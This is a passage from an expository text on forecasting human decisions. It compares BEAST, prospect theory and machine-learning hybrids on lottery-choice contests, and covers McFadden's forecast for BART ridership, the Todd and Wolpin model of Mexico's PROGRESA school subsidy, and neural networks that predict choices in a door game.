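Suppose someone imagines two pairs of outcomes. The unbiased tool gives 4 for B against 3, which puts B ahead by 1, and the pessimistic tool puts B behind by 3. On average, B is behind by 1. B's higher expected value reduces that deficit by 0.2, to 0.8, so this person takes the sure 3 shekels unless the random error favours B by more than 0.8.

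To forecast what share of people will choose B, the analyst simulates many such people. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), which uses BEAST as a benchmark, simulates 1,500 for each problem. In its version, each person imagines up to three pairs and has an error with a standard deviation between 0 and 7. Such errors often outweigh a difference of 0.8, so the model can forecast the share fairly well without predicting any one person's choice. Each person also has a number, β, that sets their probability of using the unbiased tool at 1/(β + 1), and the remaining probability is split equally among the other three tools. Someone with a β of 2 uses the unbiased tool a third of the time.

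BEAST can reproduce the choices that no utility function fits. If the options are a 25% chance of 3 shekels and a 20% chance of 4, the worst outcome is nothing in both cases, so the pessimistic tool no longer favours A and more people choose the 4. The model can also give a rare event too much weight or too little. In a lottery that pays 1 shekel with a 90% chance and loses 10 otherwise, three unbiased draws miss the loss 73% of the time, but the uniform tool produces it in half of its draws. Experimenters have found that people tend to overweight rare events when they read about them and underweight them when they learn about them from experience.

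*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026) explains why people in this model imagine outcomes in such odd ways. They don't fully trust the description of a lottery, but use it as a reminder of similar situations and do what worked there. Pessimism makes sense if the person offering the bet might influence the result. Some readers of the LessWrong post on risk aversion said something close to this about a stranger's coin.

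BEAST retains part of utility theory. Its first term is an expected utility in which every shekel counts the same, and the simulated person still takes whichever option comes out ahead. Unlike in utility theory, though, a lottery has no fixed value of its own. The model draws the two imagined outcomes together, so that a lucky draw for one option tends to go with a lucky draw for the other, and compares the outcomes in each pair. The appeal of B therefore depends on what the person would give up for it, which Agassi and Plonsky describe as anticipated regret.

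A sceptic could call the uniform tool a kind of decision weight. Agassi and Plonsky answer that the tool doesn't use the probabilities and works the same way when they are unknown. That is true of a single draw, but if someone uses the uniform tool half the time and the unbiased tool otherwise, a 10% chance of winning gets an average weight of 30%. Prospect theory also gives small chances too much weight, so the two theories differ more in the process they describe than in some of their forecasts.

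### CPC15 and CPC18

CPC15 attracted 25 entries. The organisers had published BEAST as a baseline, and according to *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016), 14 of the entries were variants of it. Variants took the top 13 places. The paper's own entry, which gave a learning algorithm some behavioural features, came 14th and beat every model that didn't start from BEAST. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) notes that no entry based on prospect theory reached the top ten.

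Ido Erev helped to create BEAST and to organise both contests, and entrants who receive a working model only need to improve it. The number of BEAST variants is therefore weak evidence for the model, but their top places are stronger evidence because every entry faced the same test. The problems weren't biased against prospect theory, since they included the effects that had led Kahneman and Tversky to propose it, as Erev and colleagues point out.

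For CPC18 the organisers widened the range of problems and encouraged entrants to use machine learning. They released data on 210 problems for training and held back 60 for the test. The data covered 694,500 choices by 926 people, who each faced 30 problems and chose 25 times in each. From the sixth choice on, participants saw what both options had just paid, and in some problems they didn't know the probabilities. In the new experiments, they received the payoff from one randomly selected choice and left with about 40 shekels (some $11) on average. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results.

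Their first version scored models by the equivalent number of observations. Suppose that instead of building a model we ask n people and use their average answer as a forecast for everyone else. The mean squared error of this forecast is v/n, where v is the variance of one person's answer. A model's score is the n at which such a poll would forecast as well as the model does:

equivalent number of observations = v / mean squared distance between the model's forecasts and the true choice rates

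If each person chooses once and half pick each option, v is 0.25. A model that typically misses the true rate by 10 percentage points has a mean squared distance of 0.01, so its score is 25. Without the model, we would need the choices of 25 people to estimate the rate equally well.

Twenty teams submitted models. The winner, a hybrid model called BEAST-GB, scored 23.7. The best entry that used theory without machine learning scored 22.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th. Since the score is inversely proportional to the error, the theory-free entry's error was about 56% larger than the winner's, and the theory-only entry's about 4% larger. A single entry is weak evidence about machine learning in general, and four entries that used theory finished below it. But Bourgin and colleagues report that a wide range of standard learning algorithms also performed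 very poorly on the CPC15 data when given only the prizes and probabilities.

BEAST-GB uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors. Its inputs include the description of the two lotteries and simple comparisons such as the difference between their expected values. They also include measures inspired by BEAST, such as how much more often one lottery pays better than the other, and BEAST's own forecast. When Plonsky and colleagues removed that forecast and retrained the model, its mean squared error more than doubled. Removing the simple comparisons made very little difference.

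The contest also allowed a fairly direct comparison with prospect theory. On problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, the kind classical theories were made for, BEAST scored 15.2 and a random utility version of cumulative prospect theory, based on the logit formula, scored 7.2. The organisers had fitted prospect theory to these problems but had not fitted BEAST to them.

Fitting prospect theory to the contest's problems removed much of what distinguishes it from expected value with some noise, which helps to explain the poor result. In the fitted version, losses count only 1.14 times as much as gains, compared with twice as much in the earlier example of loss aversion, and the value of money is nearly a straight line (an exponent of 0.91). With these numbers, the theory predicts that people will accept Neville's coin flip, to lose 50 or gain 55, about 45% of the time.

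In an April 2024 revision of the paper, Plonsky and colleagues reported the models' completeness instead, with random guessing as the baseline:

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − lowest achievable error)

The errors are mean squared errors on the test problems. The lowest achievable error is above zero, because even the true choice rate in the whole population would differ slightly from the rate in a sample of a hundred people. On CPC18, the original BEAST is 88.9% complete and BEAST-GB is 92.6% complete, so machine learning removed about a third of the avoidable error that BEAST left.

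All of these are forecasts of group behaviour. In a separate track of CPC18, entrants forecast how 30 individuals would choose in five problems each, and could study 625 choices each person had made in other problems. The benchmark used none of that data. Its forecast for each person was the average behaviour of the others who had faced the same problem. None of the 12 submissions beat it. The winner closely resembled the benchmark, and the other leading entries relied on it heavily. So even 625 choices didn't reveal enough about a person's tastes to improve on the average of at least 90 strangers. Without data on strangers in the same problem, the person's own record might have been more useful.

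### Thirteen thousand problems

Machine learning usually needs more than a few hundred examples, so Bourgin and colleagues first trained a neural network on BEAST's forecasts for about 100,000 invented problems, then adjusted it to the small set of real answers. The resulting network predicted the data from both contests better than the earlier models. They also collected a much larger data set, choices13k, with more than 240,000 human judgements on over 13,000 problems. They gathered these through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

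In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues used choices13k to measure what each assumption of utility theory costs in accuracy. They trained a ladder of neural networks, each with fewer restrictions than the one below:

- A learned version of expected utility can give money any curve, but multiplies the resulting utilities by the stated probabilities.
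- A learned version of prospect theory can also bend the probabilities in any way.
- A more general network looks at all the prizes and probabilities of a lottery together and gives the lottery a single value. It still judges each lottery on its own.
- The context-dependent network sees both lotteries at once and can produce any pattern of choice between them.

The most flexible network forecast best, with a mean squared error of 0.0113, or a typical error of 10 to 11 percentage points. The utility networks left much of the variation unexplained, even though they could learn the best possible curves from thousands of problems. On this data set, assuming that people value each lottery separately makes predictions less accurate. The utility networks' results are stronger evidence of this than the failure of any particular formula, because a bad choice of curve can't explain them.

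Peterson and colleagues then looked for an interpretable theory. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, they arrived at a mixture of familiar theories, in which the curves that people apply depend on features of the problem, such as the largest and smallest prizes and how widely the outcomes vary. In June 2026, other researchers reported that symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas that fit the data, had found some that match the neural model. If that holds up, predicting this accurately doesn't require a black box, though a short formula isn't necessarily a utility function.

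To test whether theory still helps with this much data, Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on growing portions of choices13k. With just 176 problems, its error was 0.0111, slightly lower than the context-dependent network's error with about 9,000. With all the training data, its error fell to 0.00842, which makes it 96.2% complete. In the final version of the paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) concluded that anchoring predictions on behavioural theory helps even in data-rich settings.

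Without BEAST's forecast among its inputs, however, the fully trained model's error was 0.00856, which isn't significantly worse. Without the measures inspired by BEAST as well, it was 0.00915. That version used only the lotteries and simple comparisons between them, yet it kept about three-quarters of BEAST-GB's lead over the context-dependent network. Most of the lead must therefore come from the learning algorithm and the simple comparisons rather than from behavioural theory. Theory makes a large difference when data are scarce and a small but measurable one when data are plentiful.

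### Where prospect theory does well

In 2022, Lisheng He, Pantelis Analytis and Sudeep Bhatia compared 58 published models of risky choice on data from many earlier experiments, and a version of cumulative prospect theory came first. They left out BEAST because fitting it requires simulations. The problems were also simpler than those in the contests. Each lottery had at most two outcomes, and participants knew all the probabilities and received no feedback.

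Plonsky and colleagues tested BEAST on these data, which they call HAB22, without adjusting its parameters. It was 36% complete, against 93.8% for the best version of prospect theory. BEAST puts a lot of weight on expected value, which people in many of these experiments largely ignored. It still ranked the problems fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82 with the observed ranking, so a learning algorithm could correct its forecasts. BEAST-GB reached 94.8%, a statistically significant but very small improvement on prospect theory.

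| Data | Cumulative prospect theory | BEAST, parameters unchanged | BEAST-GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 25 two-prize lotteries are worth to people | 95% | – | – |
| HAB22: pairs of simple lotteries, no feedback | 93.8% | 36% | 94.8% |
| CPC18: varied pairs, some with feedback or unknown probabilities | below 67%* | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| choices13k | – | 65.8% | 96.2% |

*Only on problems with stated probabilities and no feedback.

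The percentages in the table measure completeness. The 95% comes from the experiment on certainty equivalents that Fudenberg and colleagues analysed, where the baseline was the lottery's expected value. The other rows use random guessing as the baseline, which is easier to beat. The "below 67%" is inferred from two results. A hybrid model given prospect theory's forecasts instead of BEAST's was 67% complete on those problems, and Plonsky and colleagues found that every theory did worse alone than as an input to a hybrid.

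So a utility model that distorts probabilities can be nearly complete for both single lotteries and pairs. How well it predicts choices between pairs depends on which pairs the experimenters choose. Agassi and Plonsky examined this with AdaBEAST, a more adaptable version of BEAST that drops the fixed weight on expected value and lets the frequency of each sampling tool vary. They repeated the comparison on 15 of the original 19 data sets, having found errors in three of the others and repeated problems in the fourth. AdaBEAST beat all 58 models in the only two data sets whose problems were all selected at random. Prospect theory tended to do better where experimenters had designed the problems by hand, often to provoke a particular effect. The evidence from randomly selected problems is limited, though, because it comes from only two data sets, one of them from the CPC15 study, for which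 BEAST was built.

The models' ranking also depends on whose choices they forecast. When Agassi and Plonsky fitted each model to a person's choices and then forecast the same person's choices in other problems, prospect theory did best. AdaBEAST came fifth for lotteries with both gains and losses, and tenth for those with only gains. When the models forecast the choices of people they hadn't been fitted to, BEAST and AdaBEAST rose into the top three for mixed gains and losses, and neither was significantly worse than prospect theory. A person's fitted utility curve and decision weights seem to capture something that helps to forecast that person's choices in new problems, but not a stranger's choices.

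Srivastava and colleagues compared 16 models and found that even simple expected utility was hard to beat. Their finding and the HAB22 results make it difficult to accept Erev and colleagues' complaint about models that "consistently produce poor predictions", if it is meant to cover prospect theory everywhere. The complaint is better supported on the varied problems used in the contests. Erev and colleagues also concede that a winning algorithm may be too complex to teach us much about psychology, and they suggest further contests that would reward explanations.

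Unknown probabilities cause a different problem for utility models. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. Let p be the probability they give to drawing red from the second urn. If they prefer the first urn when red wins, p must be less than 0.5. If they also prefer it when black wins, 1 − p must be less than 0.5 too, which is impossible. Daniel Ellsberg published this paradox in 1961, and the CPC18 problems include a version of it. Changing the utility curve can't explain these choices, because all the bets have the same prize. To predict them, an analyst has to add a theory of how people treat unknown odds. BEAST includes a rule for estimating an option's expected value when the odds are unknown.

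### Students in the laboratory and workers online

A model may predict choices in new problems well and still fail with a new group of participants. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network like the one Bourgin and colleagues built, trained first on BEAST's forecasts and then fine-tuned on the CPC15 data. Its mean squared error, multiplied by 100, was 0.53 on the CPC15 test problems and 2.77 on the choices13k problems, so its typical error rose from about 7 to about 17 percentage points. BEAST's mean squared error, on the same scale, also rose, from 0.98 to 2.53.

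The larger data set didn't produce a more general model either. A network trained only on choices13k had an error of 1.30 on that data set's test problems and 1.94 on those of CPC15. Thomas and colleagues call this dataset bias, meaning that people in the two studies behaved systematically differently and each network learned the behaviour of the group it was trained on.

To find the difference, they had both networks forecast the same problems. The network trained on the online data gave less extreme forecasts, especially where one option was clearly likely to pay more. Online participants' choices were more evenly split, even when one option was at least as good as the other in every respect. This suggested that some of them weren't paying much attention. If 20% of people pick at random and 95% of the rest choose B, 86% of all participants will choose B.

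Thomas and colleagues added this kind of guessing, along with some random variation among the other participants, to the network trained on the laboratory data. Its error on the choices13k test problems fell from 2.77 to 1.53, and they estimate that noise accounts for more than half of the difference between the data sets. With the same noise, its error on the CPC15 test problems rose from 0.53 to 1.43, so the laboratory participants must have guessed much less often. A forecast of what online workers will click should include the guesses, but anyone estimating how those workers value money should try to remove them, or the fitted curve will partly reflect guesses made out of boredom.

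Training on many different experiments may help a model generalise to new settings better than training on one very large experiment. HAB22 combines 15 experimental settings, and Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on 14 of them at a time to predict choices in the one left out. It was 85.3% complete on average, without any data from that setting's participants. On problems that appeared in more than one setting, its error was 10% lower than that of a forecast using the share of people who had chosen each option when they faced the same problem elsewhere.

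## Forecasting what has not happened yet: new lotteries, a new railway, a new school subsidy

The lottery contests tested models on new problems, but those problems came from the same source as the old ones. Planners often need a forecast for something that has no precedent in their data, such as a railway that hasn't opened. A method that only learns patterns in past choices has little relevant data in such cases, but a utility function can still assign a value to the new option. Economists have tested the accuracy of forecasts made this way for unfamiliar lotteries, a new transport system in San Francisco and a school subsidy in Mexico.

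### From one group of people to another

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, collected data from 44 groups of people who had told experimenters how much they valued various two-prize lotteries. The groups came from 14 papers, and 30 of the groups came from a single study of attitudes to risk around the world. Andrews and colleagues compared two utility models with two machine-learning methods. The utility models were expected utility with the power formula, which has one adjustable number, and cumulative prospect theory, which has four. The machine-learning methods were a random forest and kernel regression, which forecasts a lottery's value mainly from the answers to similar lotteries.

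They first fitted and tested each model within a single group. Both machine-learning methods beat both utility models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

Next they fitted each model to one group and used it, unchanged, to forecast the answers of another. They call the resulting error the transfer error. It is hard to interpret on its own, because some groups are harder to predict than others. If the members of one group typically differ by $10 about what a lottery is worth, a model that misses by $11 is doing well. If they typically differ by $2, it is doing terribly. So Andrews and colleagues also calculated a normalised version:

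normalised transfer error = error on the new group / lowest error of any of the models when fitted to the new group itself

A ratio of 1 means that a model fitted in another setting does as well as the best model fitted in the setting being predicted. In the example, the two groups have ratios of about 1.1 and 5.5.

The 44 groups give 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to learn from one group and forecast another. The middle 90% of the ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two methods transfer equally well in favourable cases, but the random forest transfers much worse in unfavourable ones.

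These ranges are also forecasts for a 45th group. If the new group comes from the same kind of source as the others, a model fitted to one randomly chosen old group will have a ratio within the range with a probability of at least

2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1 = 0.81

The guarantee is 81% and not 90% because 44 groups give only an approximate idea of how much groups vary.

A further measure compares a model's error on the new group with its error after refitting to that group. The machine-learning methods do even worse on this measure, so someone using a random forest has much more to gain from collecting fresh data than someone using prospect theory. Liang argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be worth more than one that predicts very accurately in a single setting, because people can use the first model to apply what they learned in one setting to decisions in another.

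### New people or new lotteries?

Flexible methods may transfer badly because they learn the quirks of one group. For example, researchers found that in neighbourhoods with many Chinese residents, houses with numbers ending in 4 sold for 2.2% less, and those ending in 8 for 2.5% more. A random forest trained on one of these neighbourhoods would learn this pattern and apply it in places where buyers don't care about house numbers.

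Andrews and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. Prospect theory is itself very flexible on lotteries with two prizes, as its low restrictiveness score showed. They also repeated the analysis using only the 30 groups from the worldwide study. Twenty-nine of those groups had valued the same 27 lotteries, and the other group had valued 23 of them. With the lotteries held nearly constant, the ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable across the methods. Some difference remained on the other two measures, but prospect theory and the random forest were closer than before. New lotteries had therefore hurt the machine-learning methods more than new people had. (Black boxes can also fail with new people, as the networks trained on laboratory choices did with online workers, but BEAST did badly there too.)

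Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference with a very small data set, in which people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. The power formula fits this with an exponent of about 0.58. (The paper prints a different exponent, but it gives almost the same forecast.) A decision tree fits just as well by predicting $3 for every lottery. If people elsewhere value the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. But if a new lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11, the power formula forecasts about $10.90, while the tree still forecasts $3.

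The tree's forecast is absurd because nobody would sell this lottery for less than its worst prize. Requiring the forecast to lie between the two prizes would remove most of the tree's error, and an analyst could add that rule to a machine-learning method without a utility function. So the example shows that some structure helps, but not that the structure has to be a utility curve.

The gap also depends heavily on the training data. In three of the 44 groups, all the lotteries had the same pair of prizes and differed only in their probabilities. When the models were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times in all other cases. The three groups supplied the training data in only 129 of the 1,892 combinations, or 7%, but that is enough to affect the upper end of a range that leaves out the worst 5%. When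 Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three groups instead of one, the utility models' lead shrank.

The 81% guarantee assumes that the new case resembles a random draw from the old ones. Andrews and colleagues point out that data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to satisfy this assumption. To put a range on a forecast for a new policy, they would need many earlier policy forecasts with known outcomes. Without such a collection, we have to learn what we can from individual forecasts.

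### A railway that nobody had ridden

In 1970, planners mostly forecast urban travel with gravity models. They divided a city into zones and assumed that the number of trips between two zones rises with the zones' sizes and falls with the travel time between them, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. Gravity models are behavioural predictors because they assume nothing about what travellers want. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), the economist Daniel McFadden recalls two objections to them. Grouping people by zone loses details such as whether someone has a car available. The models also reveal little about what happens when a city reroutes a bus line or opens a new railway.

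McFadden proposed forecasting individual travellers' choices with a random utility model, in which the random part also represents differences in taste between people. As the bus fare rises, travellers come to prefer the car at different fares, so the share taking the bus falls gradually.

To apply the model to a new kind of transport, the analyst gives utility to the features of a journey instead of to cars and buses as such. Suppose commuters' choices between cars and buses lead her to this formula for the fixed part of utility (the numbers are invented):

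V = −0.5 × cost in dollars − 0.04 × minutes riding − 0.08 × minutes walking or waiting

A minute on foot is then as bad as two minutes in a seat, and commuters would pay 8 cents to shorten the ride by a minute. To include a train, she only needs its fare and its timetable and the distance to the station. The logit formula turns the values of V into shares:

| | Cost | Riding | Walking or waiting | V | Share without train | Share with train |
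|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | $3 | 30 min | 0 min | −2.7 | 65% | 49% |
| Bus | $1 | 40 min | 15 min | −3.3 | 35% | 27% |
| Train | $2 | 20 min | 20 min | −3.4 | – | 24% |

She can forecast that 24% will take the train before anyone has taken it. But the forecast depends heavily on the weights. If a minute on foot were really as bad as three minutes in a seat, with the other weights unchanged, the train's share would be only 15%. The formula also omits features that only the train has. She cannot learn from people's earlier choices whether they enjoy a smooth ride or dislike tunnels.

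A less obvious weakness of the logit formula is that adding an option never changes the ratio between the shares of the others. In the table, the car and the bus therefore each lose 24% of their users to the train, which is implausible if the train resembles the bus more than the car. In a standard example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take red buses. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. If the analyst treats the blue buses as a new option with the same V, the formula forecasts that two-thirds of commuters will now take a bus. Later random utility models avoid this by letting the random parts of similar options' utilities rise and fall together.

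### The forecast for BART

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, was under construction around San Francisco when McFadden was looking for a test. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, forecast how they would get to work with BART running, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. McFadden gives these results for journeys to work:

| | Actual share | Forecast share | Forecast too high (+) or too low (−), in percentage points |
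|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART's share was about 15%.

The BART forecast was almost perfect, but it was the most accurate of the four. The forecasts missed by 2 percentage points on average, and an error that large for BART would have equalled a third of its actual share. McFadden says his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so had underestimated the importance of being able to reach a station by car or bus. In a model like the invented one above, this mistake would raise the forecast for the train, so some other error presumably lowered it.

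The forecast also overestimated how many people would take the bus. The logit formula may be part of the reason, although McFadden doesn't mention it. The formula assumes that BART would draw bus passengers and drivers in proportion to their numbers. If BART attracted bus passengers more than drivers, the formula would predict too many people on the bus and too few in their cars, and the forecast made both errors.

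The official forecast is a poor benchmark for comparing utility models with gravity models. According to McFadden, it was only loosely based on gravity calculations and owed something to enthusiasm for the project. BART's own forecast of its total patronage was just as optimistic. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400. It adds that few later forecasts for railways in other cities came close to the actual numbers, even though anyone could have used McFadden's models. Perhaps the forecasters didn't use them, or had reasons to prefer large numbers. A single success is also weak evidence of how often the method works, especially when people remember it because it succeeded.

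McFadden offers an explanation for why such models work even though people easily misjudge things. He describes a map of the wine regions around Bordeaux in which an optical illusion makes the town of St Émilion look closer than Margaux, although both are equally far away. He doubts that the illusion sends many tourists to St Émilion, because travellers learn to add up the distances instead of trusting their eyes. People adopt rules like this to protect themselves from serious mistakes, so they end up behaving roughly as if they had pursued their interests consistently. Friedman's billiard player learned to make the right shots through practice in much the same way.

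But practice takes time, and McFadden says that perceptions matter most when people choose between unfamiliar options. He also notes that drivers respond more to parking charges than to the gradual loss in their car's value. An analyst who adds up all the costs of driving and treats every dollar alike will therefore overestimate how many people will take a new train. McFadden thinks forecasters can now do much better by asking people in detail what they would choose in well-described hypothetical situations, which gives some evidence about the new option itself.

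### Paying parents to send their children to school

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school at least 85% of the time. The payments were highest for the first three years of secondary school, and slightly higher for girls, who traditionally left earlier. Including some smaller benefits, families received about $55 a month on average, around a quarter of their income. The government introduced part of the programme as an experiment, randomly assigning 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to go without for the time being. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the effect of the subsidy.

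Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, asked whether someone could have forecast that effect without the experiment. They fitted a utility model only to families who weren't receiving the subsidy. School was already free for all these families, so the data couldn't show how parents respond to differences in its price. But children who went to school gave up the wages they could have earned, and those wages varied from family to family.

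Todd and Wolpin explain the idea with a simplified household that has one child and chooses between school and work. The parents earn y and the child could earn w. Schooling is worth α + ε pesos to the parents, where α is the average for all families and ε varies between them. They send the child to school if

α + ε ≥ w

If ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the share of children in school is F((α − w)/σ), where F(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A subsidy of b for attending school adds b to the value of school, so the share becomes F((α + b − w)/σ).

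Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of children attend school in places where they could earn 6,000 pesos a year by working, and 84% attend in places where they could earn 4,000. The first figure implies that α is 6,000, and the second implies that σ is 2,000. A subsidy of 2,000 pesos should then raise attendance in the high-wage places from 50% to 84%. A subsidy of 1,000 should raise it to 69%, and one of 3,000 to 93%.

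The forecast depends mostly on the assumption that a peso received for attending school counts the same as a peso of wages given up. With the subsidy, a family has y + b if the child goes to school and y + w if the child works. A family without the subsidy whose parents earn y + b, and whose child could earn w − b, chooses between the same two amounts. Suppose the data contain enough of these unsubsidised families, and their tastes are similar to those of the subsidised ones. Then even a lookup table or a random forest could forecast the subsidy's effect from how many of the unsubsidised children go to school. The formula becomes necessary when the subsidy is so large that no such families exist, as with the 3,000 pesos in the example.

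The assumption could be false, because parents might regard a payment for school as money for the child but a child's wage as money for the household. A researcher with data on families that received the subsidy can let the two kinds of money have different effects, but Todd and Wolpin had ruled out using such data because they wanted a genuine forecast.

### The full model and its test

The model that Todd and Wolpin fitted follows married couples through their lives. Each year a couple decides whether to have another baby and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from the age of 12, works for pay. The couple gets utility from consumption, having children, the children's schooling and the children's help at home. School also has drawbacks, such as the distance to the nearest secondary school.

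The couple looks ahead, because a child who drops out now will find it harder to return later, so the researchers solve the problem backwards. They calculate the best choice in the last year of decisions for each situation the family might be in, then use the results to find the best choice the year before, and so on. This takes a lot of computation. A couple with three children between 12 and 15 has 54 options in a single year (3 × 3 × 3 for the children, times 2 for the decision about a baby), so the researchers had to rule out unusual combinations and approximate the value of future years.

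The surveys recorded wages only for children who worked, who had probably received better offers than the others. Todd and Wolpin estimated that the average offer was only about a third of the average wage of working children. Their model also uses each village's distance from the nearest city, which affects what children can earn but, by assumption, not how much their parents value school.

The fitted model reproduced the main facts about families without the subsidy. Nearly all children between 7 and 11 went to school, but by age 15 only 48% of boys and 40% of girls did. Between ages 11 and 12, attendance fell by 9.2 percentage points for boys and 7.3 for girls, compared with 11.8 and 9.4 in the model. The model was less accurate about wages, overestimating the average by about 10% for working boys and by 28% for working girls. These errors are a little worrying because the model relies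 on wages to estimate the effect of money.

In the experiment, the subsidy raised enrolment mainly among children aged 12 to 15, by similar amounts for girls and boys. Todd and Wolpin concluded that their model's forecasts were close to the experimental results. The journal version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), repeated the test and reached the same conclusion.

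This is better evidence than a good fit to the original data, because Todd and Wolpin chose the exact form of their utility function partly by seeing what fitted. But the forecast was not blind, because other researchers had published estimates of the programme's effects before the model appeared, and Todd had co-authored one of them. McFadden's team, by contrast, couldn't have known how many people would take BART. The test also depends on families in the villages without payments not expecting to join the programme later, since parents who did might have kept their children in school in advance. Todd and Wolpin checked this by comparing the model's fit in 1997, before the programme reached any of the villages, with its fit in 1998. The two were about equally good, so they found no strong sign of such expectations.

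The experiment measured the effect of only one schedule of payments over a short period, but a successful model can be used to forecast the effects of other policies and of longer periods. Todd and Wolpin used theirs to forecast the effects of halving or doubling the payments, paying only for the higher grades, replacing the payments with a bonus for finishing junior secondary school, and giving families money without requiring attendance. They also estimated how many children couples would have, and how much schooling those children would get, if the programme lasted for the couples' whole lives. In the model, one alternative schedule increased schooling by more than the actual programme at a similar cost. No experiment here has tested that forecast, so our confidence in it depends on the model's success with the schedule that Mexico did try.

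### Why past patterns break when policy changes

The economist Robert Lucas gave the general argument for models of this kind in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Patterns in past behaviour partly reflect the rules people lived under. When the government changes the rules, people change what they do, and the old patterns may no longer hold. To forecast the effects of a new policy, an economist therefore needs to model what the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's tastes and the available technology. Jacob Marschak had made a similar case in 1953.

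Todd and Wolpin describe a company pension plan that gave workers a strong incentive to stay until they were 55 and to leave before 65. A table of how many workers left at each age would have predicted departures well as long as the plan stayed the same. In 1982 the firm offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire, which the table could not take into account. The economists Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise fitted models to the earlier years and compared the models' forecasts with what the workers did. A model of forward-looking workers who maximise utility predicted the effect of the bonus better than a statistical model that related the chance of leaving directly to the workers' circumstances.

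Utility models don't always forecast better than statistical ones. Michael Keane and Wolpin fitted a utility model to the careers of young men between 16 and 26 and used it to forecast their occupations between 27 and 44. It predicted white-collar employment more accurately than a statistical model did, but blue-collar employment less accurately. No new policy was involved, so the old patterns on which the statistical model was based could continue. Lucas's argument gives no reason to expect a utility model to do better in such a case.

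It also doesn't guarantee that a utility model will predict best when the policy does change. The tastes an analyst fits are useful for forecasting only if they stay the same under the new policy, and they may not. If parents come to treat the school payment as part of their normal income, they may feel its withdrawal as a loss and respond more strongly than they did to its introduction. A utility function fitted before the programme, with no reference point, would not predict this. Parents who first sent a daughter to secondary school for the money may also come to value her education for its own sake and keep her there after the payments end.

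Even if tastes stay the same, wages may change. Todd and Wolpin treat the wages that children could earn as fixed. If a national programme drew a large share of children out of the fields, farmers might raise wages to attract the rest, and the subsidy would achieve less than forecast.

Forecasts fail most seriously when the utility function was wrong to begin with. McFadden's formula gave a definite prediction about a train nobody had ridden. Rabin's curve for the value of wealth, fitted to someone's refusal of small bets, also gives definite predictions about large bets, but they are absurd.

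## Models trained on millions of human choices

One way to help flexible methods with unfamiliar cases, such as a new railway, is to train them on choices from so many situations that fewer cases are unfamiliar. In 2025 a large group of researchers trained a language model, Centaur, on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts those choices better than almost all the specialised models its makers compared it with, but it has billions of parameters, so it is hard to say what it has learned. The same difficulty is easier to follow in a much smaller network.

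### Guessing the next door

*Using deep learning to predict human decisions* (Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz, 2022) used data from an online game in which 965 people chose between four doors up to 150 times. Each door paid between 1 and 98 points, and the payoffs drifted slowly. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a person's next choice from their previous four choices and rewards. It was right 72.3% of the time for people whose data it hadn't been trained on.

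They compared it with Q-learning, a standard model of someone seeking rewards. After each choice, Q-learning moves the value V of the chosen door part of the way towards the reward r:

new V = old V + α(r − old V)

If the learning rate α is 0.5, a door's value rises from 50 to 65 after it pays 80. Doors with higher values are more likely to be chosen next, so Q-learning is a kind of random utility model whose utilities come from experience. Its predictions were correct 68.2% of the time.

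The third model was a network of the same design, trained on the choices without the rewards. It could learn that people often open the doors in order, but not how many points the doors gave. It was right 69.9% of the time, more often than the model that was given the rewards. One reason is that people who find a good door keep choosing it, so their past choices carry some information about the rewards. The points were also worth no money, which may have made people less careful about earning them.

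To find out what the full network had learned, Fintz and colleagues gave all three models invented sequences on which the two simpler ones disagree:

| Last four doors | Rewards | Choice being forecast | Q-learning | Network without rewards | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | door 1 | 18% | 78% | 77% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 80, 60, 40, 20 | door 1 | 10% | 78% | 11% |
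| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20, 30, 70, 80 | door 4 | 48% | 4% | 82% |

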